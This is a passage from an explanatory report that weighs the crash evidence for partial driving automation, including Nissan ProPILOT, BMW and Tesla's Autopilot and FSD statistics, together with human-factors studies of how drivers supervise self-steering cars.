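Part of the benefit could still be real despite this check, because Cicchino knew how far each group of cars drove in total but not how far on each type of road. People who buy a system made for highways may well drive more on highways, which would distort both columns of the table.

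Suppose owners without ProPILOT drive 30% of their miles on limited-access roads and 40% on slow roads, while owners with it drive 40% and 30%. If ProPILOT had no effect and all drivers were equally careful, its owners would seem to crash a third more on limited-access roads (0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33) and a quarter less on slow ones (0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75). Correcting the rear-end results for this gives 0.74 ÷ 1.33 = 0.56 on limited-access roads and 0.57 ÷ 0.75 = 0.76 on slow roads. ProPILOT would then seem to work, because its owners' advantage would be greater on limited-access roads, where they use it.

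These percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that the two groups' driving differs by that much. ProPILOT's cruise control can also work in slow traffic, so it might have prevented a few of the rear-end crashes on slow roads. The low-speed check removes the main reason for believing that ProPILOT helps, but it does not prove that ProPILOT is useless.

### Finding no benefit is not the same as showing there is none

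The largest gap in all these studies is that researchers knew whether a car had partial automation but not whether it was on. Drivers vary widely in how much they use it. Cicchino cites a trial of Volvo's system in which drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. Individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. Drivers had never used Super Cruise, a highway system, in 28% of the GM vehicles that had it.

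Low use dilutes any measured effect, as it does for lane keeping assistance. If drivers use the system for 20% of their highway miles, it halves their crash rate while it is on, and crashes are otherwise spread evenly over those miles, the measured ratio is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, almost exactly what Cicchino found for the BMWs. If the system prevented every crash while it was on, the ratio would be 0.80, which is still well inside her interval. Her interval also includes 1.10, the ratio if the system raised the crash rate by 50% while it was on, so at that level of use the BMW data can't distinguish a perfect system from a harmful one.

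These studies support neither the claim by Autopilot's supporters that partial automation saves lives nor the claim by its critics that it makes driving more dangerous. None of the Nissan or BMW comparisons found a significantly higher crash rate in cars with partial automation.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, nonetheless called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair rule for marketing, because a company should have evidence of a safety benefit before it sells something as a safety feature. But the data don't establish that the technology is only a convenience. Cicchino's statement that there is "no convincing evidence" of prevented crashes is more accurate.

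There is slightly more evidence on Super Cruise. In a 2022 study that Cicchino describes, researchers compared GM vehicles with and without it on limited-access highways and reported no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane departure crashes. Another team used data sent by the cars, which did show when the system was on. Hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than when people drove by hand or used only cruise control in similar conditions. The system may keep a safer distance, but it may also sometimes fail to brake when a person would have, so less hard braking is only weak evidence of fewer crashes.

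### Newer systems and city streets

The Nissans and BMWs date from model years 2013 to 2019, and their makers have since replaced the systems in them. Newer cameras and software may hold the lane better and react earlier. HLDI has since studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, and Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that the benefits grow as carmakers combine and update features. The study strengthens the case for active safety features, but it doesn't test partial automation, because none of the six bundles in HLDI (2025) includes lane centering. Adaptive cruise control comes bundled with lane departure warning and automatic high beams, so its own effect again can't be isolated.

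Autopilot is the same kind of highway system as Nissan's and BMW's, so it too can prevent only a small share of crashes. Tesla owners may use Autopilot much more than BMW owners used their system, which would make any effect, good or bad, easier to detect.

The results carry over less well to FSD (Supervised), which also drives on city streets and so could prevent many crashes that a highway-only system cannot. Interstates carried 26% of American miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so other roads offer far more crashes to prevent, but also more opportunities for the software to make a mistake. Measuring the effect of FSD requires records of which system was on when each crash happened, which Tesla has for its own cars.

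## Tesla's own collision counts

Tesla's cars normally report their mileage and collisions to the company, along with whether Autopilot or FSD (Supervised) was engaged. Tesla can therefore compare its systems with people driving Teslas by hand. This could fill the largest gap in the Nissan and BMW studies if the two kinds of driving are comparable.

### From one figure a quarter to full tables

In 2018 Tesla began publishing a quarterly figure for the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on. Fortune (2026) reports 6.69 million miles for the second quarter of 2025 and 6.36 million for the third. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025), the third-quarter figure was more than six times the distance for Tesla drivers not using Autopilot, and the American average was one crash every 702,000 miles.

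But drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, while the other two figures include city streets. In Tesla's later data, people driving Teslas by hand have 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.51 on all roads, so road type alone could make Autopilot appear to reduce collisions by 58%.

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, adjusted Tesla's early figures for road type and driver age. Age matters because young drivers crash far more often per mile, so a group with few of them has a low crash rate whatever car it drives. After both adjustments, Autopilot's apparent advantage mostly or entirely disappeared.

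Tesla published a more detailed safety page for FSD in November 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported 715 major collisions in over 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla put the American average at one every 699,000 miles and advertised "7x fewer major collisions". It promised to update the page quarterly with the latest twelve months of data, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*.

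In early 2026, Teslarati (2026) reported one major collision every 5.3 million miles on FSD and one every 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. EVANNEX later gave 5.5 million miles for FSD and the same 2.2 million for driving by hand. By October, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

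The sevenfold and ninefold claims depend on a comparison with the American average. The ratio is about 2.5 when Tesla's figures are compared with those for its own manually driven cars. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports that in July Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, made the more modest claim that cars using FSD travel twice as far between collisions as manually driven cars.

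### FSD and manual driving on the same roads

Tesla's European dossier, also published as an evidence dashboard, has the most useful numbers because it splits collisions by type of road. They cover North America from January to October 2025. Tesla spent several months checking the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including whether each collision was in the right group and whether any had been counted twice. Goodall told The Verge that FSD seemed to be doing fairly well on the surface, but that he put "very little faith in these numbers" because of Tesla's past deceptions. The checks partly address his distrust, but they don't make the groups comparable.

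In those ten months, cars on FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.912 billion miles, or 0.20 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 in 24.99 billion miles, or 0.51 per million. FSD's rate was 61% lower.

As with Autopilot, part of this gap comes from where people use the system. We can correct for this by calculating how many collisions would have happened over FSD's miles at the manual-driving rate for each type of road. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads lead only to particular addresses.

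| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Collisions expected at the manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 257 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 92 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 321 |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 82 |
| All | 1,912 | 382 | 0.200 | 0.507 | 752 |

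Manual driving on FSD's mix of roads would have led to about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 44% and 54%. Applying FSD's collision rates to the mix of roads where people drive manually gives nearly the same reduction, 48%.

FSD's rate was lower on every type of road, and Tesla also reports 48% to 59% fewer minor collisions. A minor collision is one that sets off no airbag or other single-use restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

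Neither category captures much of the danger to people outside the car. If a two-tonne car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. Hard braking might take off another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, but the total would still be below the threshold. Unless a restraint fired, Tesla would count this as neither a major nor a minor collision. The dossier also doesn't report deaths or injuries separately, so its figures measure the risk of a violent impact to the car and provide little direct evidence about lives saved.

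### What the reweighting leaves out

Even with the roads matched, Tesla admits that its comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Any of these could affect when drivers turn FSD on. The drivers and cars being compared may also differ.

Suppose 30% of manual miles on one type of road are in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or a confusing construction zone, and those miles are four times as dangerous as the rest. If the easy miles have a risk of 1, the average risk of manual driving is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. If drivers use FSD less in difficult conditions, so that these make up only 15% of its miles, its average risk is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.45. FSD would then appear to reduce collisions by 24% even if it had no effect.

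Easier driving conditions could explain the whole 49% only if drivers almost never used FSD in difficult conditions. That seems unlikely, but several smaller differences could together have the same effect. If easier conditions, more careful drivers and newer cars each lowered the collision rate by 20%, the combined ratio would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, almost exactly the ratio in Tesla's data.

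It would also be hard for FSD itself to halve major collisions, because many are mainly another driver's fault. If FSD could do nothing about a third of major collisions, it would have to prevent nearly three-quarters of the rest to reach a 49% reduction. Either FSD and its supervising drivers are very good at preventing collisions together, or some of the difference comes from who uses the system, and where and when they use it.

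Confounding could also hide some of the benefit. Drivers may turn FSD on because they are tired, drunk or want to look at their phones, which is when they would have driven worst without it. Tesla, however, reports fewer signs of fatigue with FSD on. Nobody outside the company has the data to tell whether confounding, on balance, overstates or understates the benefit.

The cars differ in age. The FSD group has only cars with Hardware 4, the computer and cameras Tesla introduced in 2023, while the manual group includes Teslas up to eleven years old. Newer cars might have better brakes, headlights or AEB. But the November 2025 safety page also included older hardware, and its rate of 0.196 major collisions per million miles was almost the same as the 0.200 for Hardware 4 alone. The periods don't match exactly, but if newer cars were much safer, the rate that included older cars should have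 been noticeably higher.

In a separate study of lane changes in October and November 2025, Tesla controlled for hardware by comparing only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual lane changes, a 99% lower rate with FSD. Off the highway, the rate was 95% lower.

These reductions are suspiciously large compared with the 52% fall in all minor collisions on highways. FSD may be exceptionally good at changing lanes. But while the study makes the cars comparable, the lane changes probably still differ. FSD may change lanes mostly when there is plenty of room, while people often do so to get round a slow lorry or reach an exit in dense traffic. Tesla also doesn't explain how it classifies a lane change that the driver takes over halfway through.

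A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, and Tesla is unusually well placed to run one because, according to Teslarati, it periodically offers owners free trials of FSD. Tesla could offer the next trial to a random half of eligible owners, then compare all the miles driven in both halves, with FSD on or off, so that drivers' choices about when to engage the system wouldn't skew the comparison.

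The trial would have to be large. If owners used FSD for 20% of their miles and it halved collisions during those miles, their total collisions would fall by 10%. Detecting that reliably would take around 2.8 billion miles in each half of the trial. Tesla's North American fleet drives the combined 5.6 billion miles in about two months.

### Old Teslas without active safety features

Tesla also compares FSD with early Model S and Model X cars that have no active safety features. People driving these cars by hand had 189 major collisions in 161 million miles, or 1.18 per million. The rate for Teslas with active safety features was 57% lower, at 0.51 per million, but those features may not account for the whole difference.

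The two groups drive on nearly the same mix of roads, so road type doesn't explain the gap. But the cars without active safety features were built before September 2014, so they are at least eleven years old. They are likely to have worn suspension, older tyres and more previous owners. Their drivers may also differ, in ways nobody has measured, from people who bought a new Model Y.

Going by the police data, most of the gap has such causes, since active safety features together would prevent only about 17% of crashes. Even if Tesla's features did equally well in major collisions, the remaining ratio would be 0.43 ÷ 0.83, or 0.52. Other differences between the cars and their drivers would then have halved the collision rate by themselves. (Tesla's features could do better than 17% in crashes this serious, but probably not three times better.)

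The FSD comparison may be distorted too. Differences unrelated to the technology can apparently double the collision rate within a single company's fleet, and FSD's advantage after reweighting is also about a factor of two. The age gap in the FSD comparison is much smaller, so the distortion is probably smaller, but the reasons for doubting that the old cars show the effect of active safety features also apply to FSD to some extent.

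### Changes from 2024 to 2025

FSD's collision rate fell sharply off the highway. Tesla compared January to October in both years:

| Type of road | Major collisions per million FSD miles, 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 | 0.118 | +17% |
| Arterial | 0.241 | 0.144 | −40% |
| Urban collector | 0.672 | 0.383 | −43% |
| Local access | 1.039 | 0.597 | −43% |

FSD covered far fewer miles in 2024, so of these changes only the fall on urban collectors is statistically significant by itself. The combined fall across the three kinds of non-highway road is 41%, which is too large to be chance. Manual driving on the same roads improved by about 3%, so better weather or quieter traffic is unlikely to explain the fall. The improvement followed the release of version 13, a major software update, at the end of 2024.

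The rise on highways could easily be chance. The 2024 rate is based on only 29 collisions, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Tesla adds that highway rates also rose slightly for manual driving, by 4.6% with active safety features, but that figure comes from its statistical model. The raw rate for those drivers fell from 0.215 to 0.213, so it is doubtful that a general trend on highways explains the increase.

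If drivers were paying less attention as the software improved, a rise in collisions might appear first on highways, where supervision is dullest. But 29 collisions are too few to support that conclusion. The off-highway improvement also doesn't show that the software alone got better, because the collision rate depends partly on how many errors drivers catch. Tesla says drivers now have to disengage FSD less often and cites another study in the dossier, but that study is about fatigue and contains no disengagement figures.

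In October 2025, FSD had 15 major collisions in 13 million miles on local access roads. That is 1.16 per million miles, slightly above the manual rate of 1.03 and up from FSD's own rate of 0.49 from January to September. Tesla was moving from version 13 to version 14 at about that time, but the increase could still be due to chance, since one or two rates in a table of 32 quarterly rates are bound to look odd. Later data would settle the question.

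Motorhead argues that Tesla's more recent reports show a decline in miles per collision. He also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At the dossier's 2025 rates, that shift alone would shorten the average distance between major collisions from about 5.1 million miles to 4.7 million, even if FSD performed exactly as before on every road. A change in the overall figure is therefore weak evidence about the software until Tesla splits the figure by type of road.

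### The first counts from European customers

Tesla has since published results for about 70,000 FSD users in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the counts for 10 April to 24 August 2026. Cars on FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres, and Teslas driven by hand with active safety features had 627 in 1,296 million. Tesla's headline figure is 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD.

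Differences in road type also inflate this figure. FSD had 3 collisions in 65.5 million km on highways and 9 in 36.6 million km elsewhere. At the manual collision rates for those roads, the same distances would produce about 40 collisions, so the ratio adjusted for road type is about 3.4. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone means the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.5.

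The count is unstable. EVwire (2026) reported six collisions up to 26 July, none of them on highways. Four weeks later the total had doubled, although the distance driven had risen by little more than half. The European results agree in direction with the North American ones, but they are too few to show that FSD works better in Europe.

Tesla also compares FSD's collision rate in North America with that of manual driving in Europe, where collision rates are lower. On highways the two are nearly equal, at 0.118 and 0.117 major collisions per million miles. Compared with manual highway driving in North America, manual driving in Europe is therefore associated with about the same reduction as using FSD. FSD could still reduce collisions in Europe, where its own rate might also be lower, but the comparison shows how much the surroundings can change a collision rate.

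### The average American vehicle

Most public criticism has been about the larger ratios. In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation into Tesla's safety statistics and the people who label its training videos (reprinted by Carrier Management, 2026). Ten of the eleven traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. Phil Koopman had already called the November page "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

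Their main objection is that Tesla compares two kinds of crash. For its own cars, it counts airbag deployments. For the American average, it divides all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many crashes damage a wheel or radiator badly enough to need a tow without setting off an airbag. The national count also includes every vehicle in those crashes, even one that drives away with a scratched bumper.

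On its safety page, Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match because the government's broadest crash sample consists largely of minor crashes, nearly 72% of them with property damage only, and its fatality records cover only the worst crashes. But the database of tow-away crashes that Tesla chose also records airbag deployments separately, and those would have been a closer match.

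Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made that comparison for Reuters. Tesla executives had claimed that cars using its systems went ten times farther between crashes than the average driver. When he counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the figure fell to about three times, according to the copy of the article on MEXC.

If the corrected figure is right and Autopilot's 6.4 million miles between crashes is three times the national average, the average American vehicle goes about 2.1 million miles between airbag crashes. That is close to the distance for a Tesla driven by hand with active safety features, so this rough calculation doesn't suggest that Teslas driven by hand crash much less often than other vehicles. The definitions still don't match perfectly, since Tesla counts other single-use restraints as well as airbags, and government data omit crashes that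 nobody reports.

It also undermines Tesla's claim that Teslas without active safety features best represent the average vehicle because they are about as old. These Teslas have a major collision every 850,000 miles, more than twice as often as the corrected average. Their collision rate is similar to Tesla's "US average" only because that average includes so many crashes in which no airbag deployed.

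Another problem is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average vehicle in the US is 12.8, and newer cars of any make tend to crash less. Koopman compared Tesla's claim to boasting, "My jet airplane is faster than your World War II bomber." Benedetti's threefold difference isn't adjusted for vehicle age either.

Some of Tesla's other national figures are estimates. No government database counts minor collisions as Tesla defines them, so the company assumes that the national ratio of minor to major collisions is the same as for its own manually driven cars. In the dossier that ratio is 38,616 to 12,668, or 3.05. Dividing the national figure of 699,000 miles per major collision by 3.05 gives one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Fortune used that figure as the human benchmark when it judged Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla uses a similar method to split the national rate between highways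 and other roads.

Some errors work against Tesla. The company points out that Americans don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas its cars report crashes automatically. The missing crashes make the national average look better than it is. Tesla concedes that its assumptions may skew that average either way, and says the most valid comparison is with manual driving in its own cars. It argues that the American average "simply reinforces" the conclusion from that comparison.

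That defence is reasonable for the research but weak for the advertising. Tesla's headlines use the sevenfold and ninefold figures, although the comparison it considers most valid gives a ratio of about 2.5 before any adjustment for roads. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026).

The mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes doesn't affect the 49% reduction, because Tesla applies the same definition to FSD and manual driving in its own cars. Vehicle age still affects it, but less, because the age gap between Hardware 4 cars and other Teslas is smaller. Everything Reuters found about the tenfold claim is therefore compatible with FSD roughly halving major collisions.

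In Reuters' interviews with former staff, seven of nine data labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, and they described clips of cars nearly hitting children and entering construction zones. Their accounts show that serious errors happen, but people who spend their days reviewing failures can't easily judge how rare those failures are.

### The five-second window and missing reports

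Two other objections do apply to the comparison within Tesla's fleet. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised both in a June letter to NHTSA, along with the objections about tow-away crashes and old cars (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. If Tesla counted only collisions with FSD on at impact, it would miss those where FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel a second before the crash. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD if the driver causes it by taking over unnecessarily within those five seconds.

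The senators object that Tesla's window is shorter than the 30 seconds NHTSA uses when it requires companies to report crashes. Suppose FSD enters the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and an oncoming car hits the Tesla eight seconds later while the driver is trying to get back. Tesla would count this as a manual collision, although FSD created the danger. This misclassification lowers FSD's collision rate and slightly raises the manual rate.

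Tesla counted 382 major collisions in which FSD was on or had been off for less than five seconds. At the rate for manual driving, there would have been 752. To erase that difference, about 370 more collisions would have to have happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD disengaged, nearly as many as Tesla counted. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds and 900 metres in 30, and most dangers that FSD creates should end in a crash or an escape well before then.

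A smaller effect is quite possible. If the longer window added 20%, or 76 collisions, FSD's reduction would shrink from 49% to 39%. Some of those collisions wouldn't be FSD's fault, because drivers also switch it off for ordinary reasons, such as to park, and may then hit something. A 30-second window makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, which would rather see too many crashes than too few. Neither window is obviously right for calculating a collision rate. Tesla could settle most of this dispute by publishing the collision counts for both windows.

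The other objection is that Tesla may not learn of every crash. Tesla acknowledges on its safety page that poor mobile reception or damage to the car's communication systems can prevent a report. The senators, citing Koopman, say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla's counts may therefore omit some of the most severe crashes.

Missing crash reports make Tesla's rates look too low beside the American average, which comes from police reports and doesn't depend on the car's modem. Most of this effect should cancel out when comparing Teslas with FSD on and off, because a violent crash can destroy the modem in either case. If Tesla lost 5% of reports in both groups, the ratio between them wouldn't change. The ratio would be misleading only if the losses were unequal, for instance because people used FSD more on remote roads without reception, or because crashes with FSD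 on were more severe. Fatal crashes are a small share of all airbag crashes, so losing some of them would barely change the overall ratio, but it could seriously distort any claim about deaths.

The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to disclose their mileage, crash severity, road types and the methods behind their public claims about safety. NHTSA currently collects crash reports without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, so outsiders can't check Tesla's figures against an independent count.

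### Fewer emergency stops

Tesla also cites AEB activations as evidence, because emergency stops are more common than collisions. In North America in 2025, AEB activated 31 times per million highway miles on FSD and 119 times per million in manual driving. Tesla reasons that each activation marks a near miss, so fewer activations mean fewer dangerous situations.

If that were right, collisions and activations should fall by similar amounts on each type of road. They don't:

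| Type of road | Fewer AEB activations with FSD | Fewer major collisions with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 74% | 45% |
| Arterial | 80% | 69% |
| Urban collector | 81% | 50% |
| Local access | 84% | 40% |

The drop in AEB activations with FSD is largest on local access roads, where the drop in collisions is smallest. Overall, FSD has far fewer activations than manual driving but about twice as many major collisions per activation, with about one for every 177 activations compared with one for every 370 in manual driving.

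Part of the reason may be that FSD keeps a steady distance and brakes early, so it probably avoids many of the close approaches that trigger AEB when an impatient driver is at the wheel. Most of those would have ended harmlessly anyway, and some activations are false alarms, so removing them lowers the count much more than it lowers the danger.

Because FSD and AEB share cameras, glare can hide a stopped lorry from both, and the car may then hit it without any AEB activation. A count of AEB activations could therefore miss the failures that matter most in partial automation. The count works best when AEB is an independent check on the driving, and AEB is less independent of FSD than of a human driver.

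Finally, a driver who brakes in time prevents the AEB activation as well as the crash. Tesla's European test drivers, whom the company trains to intervene as little as possible, had about as many AEB activations per mile on local access roads as customers driving manually. That result comes from only 37 activations, and the roads may have differed. But it raises the possibility that part of the 84% reduction among American customers comes from drivers braking before AEB activates.

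## What drivers do when the car steers

Tesla's collision counts can't show how many of FSD's mistakes drivers catch, so researchers have to watch drivers to find out how well they supervise the car. The researchers had reason to expect lapses, because psychologists had already spent decades studying people who supervise machines when Tesla released Autosteer.

### Why supervising is hard

Engineers tend to automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to a person, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this can make the person's job harder. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without practice,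 and an emergency takes more skill than normal operation. Operators may therefore need the most training for the most successful systems, which rarely require them to step in.

Bainbridge's main remedy for wandering attention was an alarm. But an alarm sounds only for failures the machine detects, and a car can miss some of its most dangerous errors, such as steering towards a barrier its software hasn't recognised. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

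Taken literally, that advice would rule out much of partial automation, but driving on a motorway differs from monitoring a control room because the view keeps changing and drivers who miss a failure may be hurt themselves. Her argument is a good reason to expect drivers to watch less closely when the car steers, but it isn't enough to predict how much less closely, or whether the software makes up for it.

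Raja Parasuraman, another psychologist, studied what he and his colleagues called complacency. Operators check a system less after it has worked well for a long time, and they respond especially badly the first time it fails. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) applied this research to driving. It also cites an analysis of 18 studies from aviation and other industries, in which more automation improved routine performance but left people less able to recover when something went wrong.

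Complacency is only part of the problem, because drivers can fail as supervisors in several ways. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and Autopilot isn't braking:

- A distracted driver is reading a message.
- A drowsy driver's eyes are closing.
- An overreliant driver has stopped watching closely, because the car has braked for every lorry so far.
- A driver with a mistaken belief about the system is wide awake and looking straight at the lorry, but expects the car to brake.

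These failures overlap, since drivers who rely too much on the system are more tempted to pick up a phone. They need different remedies, though, because a camera can't detect a driver's mistaken belief about the system.

Many drivers seem to believe that partially automated cars can drive themselves. *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (Reuters, 2022) describes an IIHS survey in which regular users of Autopilot, GM's Super Cruise or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were more likely to eat or text while using the system. Carmakers may encourage this. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) reports that in May 2024 an NHTSA official asked Tesla to "revisit its communications" because its public statements suggested that its cars could drive themselves. Tesla's manuals said they could not.

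### A rubbish bag on a test track

Victor and colleagues, who worked for Volvo, tested how attentive drivers respond to a hazard the car won't handle. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. Each spent about half an hour on a Swedish test track in an XC90 with special software that steered and controlled speed almost perfectly. The XC90 followed another car at about 70 km/h until that car swerved, revealing an obstacle in the lane about three seconds ahead.

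The first 30 drivers had only brief instructions to supervise, and nothing reminded them to watch the road. The obstacle was an inflatable car, and the XC90 braked for it by itself. Only one driver steered before the car braked. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, the longest for 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

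For the other 76 drivers, the researchers added warnings for inattention and explained the car's limits more carefully. They also stopped the car from braking on its own, so the driver had to act.

| Drivers | Preparation | What the car reminded them to do | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual | Watch the road | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road | 7 (23%) |
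| 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, a rubbish bag or the inflatable car, although they were looking at it. The reminders had worked, in that drivers watched the road far more than the first group had. But many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. (They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their own inaction.)

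*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) also found that only drivers with high trust crashed and that having to hold the wheel made no difference. Its 76 drivers appear to be the same people, so it is a closer look at the same experiment rather than a second confirmation.

The 28% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that drivers miss on real roads. The track had no other traffic, a safety driver sat in the car, and the inflatable car didn't look real. Some drivers said they knew it was a test and that hitting the obstacle probably wasn't dangerous. With only 76 drivers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19% to 39%. The experiment also had no group driving by hand, so it can't show how many people would have hit the bag without the automation.

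A driving simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared people supervising the automation with people driving by hand. When hazards developed, those supervising made their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted early instead of waiting until they had to react. A limitation of simulators is that nobody can get hurt in one, but that applies equally to both groups.

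Seeing the car make one mistake in an otherwise perfect drive may not be enough to make a driver more careful. Fifteen minutes before the 16 drivers in the top row reached the bag, their car drifted into the next lane and stayed there for up to 18 seconds. Six of them let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. Autopilot and FSD make small mistakes more often, which may keep their drivers more alert.

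### Watching Tesla owners

The best-known evidence in Autopilot's favour is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of Tesla owners. Lex Fridman, whose interview with Musk that year was the source of the comparison with lift operators, led the study. The owners drove 323,384 miles in cars fitted with recording equipment, with Autopilot on for 34.8% of those miles. The team reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found about 8,700 "tricky situations" that could have caused trouble.

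According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the tricky situations and reacted promptly in another 4.5%. Fridman's team classed the remaining 4.9% as "other" and found no slow or missed responses. The team concluded that the drivers had kept "functional vigilance", meaning they stayed attentive enough to do the job.

The way Fridman's MIT team chose its cases is a bigger problem than his alleged bias towards Tesla. The team looked for tricky situations around Autopilot disengagements, and in most of these the driver had presumably just taken over. If a driver was reading a message while Autopilot drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself, there was no disengagement, so the sample missed the lapse. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* accused Fridman of leaning towards Tesla partly because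 the project's stated aim was to learn how driving with AI can be "safe and enjoyable", which is a weak reason to reject the data.

The study was also too small to detect rare failures, since it covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. Teslas driven by hand have 0.21 major collisions per million highway miles, and at that rate we would expect about 0.02 major collisions in the whole study. Even if drivers using Autopilot crashed ten times as often, a study this size would probably not record a single one. The study does show that drivers usually deal well with problems they can see coming, which is valuable because those are probably the most common kind.

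Another MIT team, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), studied 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off on the highway without any emergency. Their paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, compared where drivers looked before and after. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and less often at things that mattered for driving.

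The clearest difference was in glances down or at the centre of the dashboard. With Autopilot on, 22% of these lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving, according to ScienceAlert. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 60 metres in two seconds. Drivers did not make up for the longer glances by watching the road for longer between them.

Drivers often take over just before a maneuver, such as changing lanes or leaving the highway, that gives them a reason to watch the road more closely. Comparing the minutes before and after a takeover therefore probably exaggerates Autopilot's effect.

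In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic, drivers looked down and at the centre screen more as soon as they switched Autopilot on. The proportion of driving with no hands on the wheel rose by 32%. Boredom can't set in that fast, so these drivers seem to have decided, consciously or not, how much attention the car needed. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described being caught out when the car was new: "I was just not paying attention."

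These results are compatible with Fridman's. People can look away more when the road is easy and still look up in time for most hazards. That habit is dangerous mainly when a hazard comes without warning, such as a sudden swerve.

The danger of looking away from the road with Autopilot on is uncertain. In ordinary driving, glances away of more than two seconds are associated with a higher risk of crashing, but nobody is steering properly during those glances. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while the driver looks away. Supporters can fairly argue that looking at a phone is less dangerous with Autopilot on, and gaze studies can't refute this because they don't measure how often drivers crash. Critics can reply that this depends on how often the software fails without warning, which Tesla doesn't publish.

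### A month with the car

Owners already have habits by the time researchers study them, so IIHS and MIT lent cars to people who were new to the technology to see how habits form. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and the other ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering (IIHS, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*). The researchers recorded how often drivers took both hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics.

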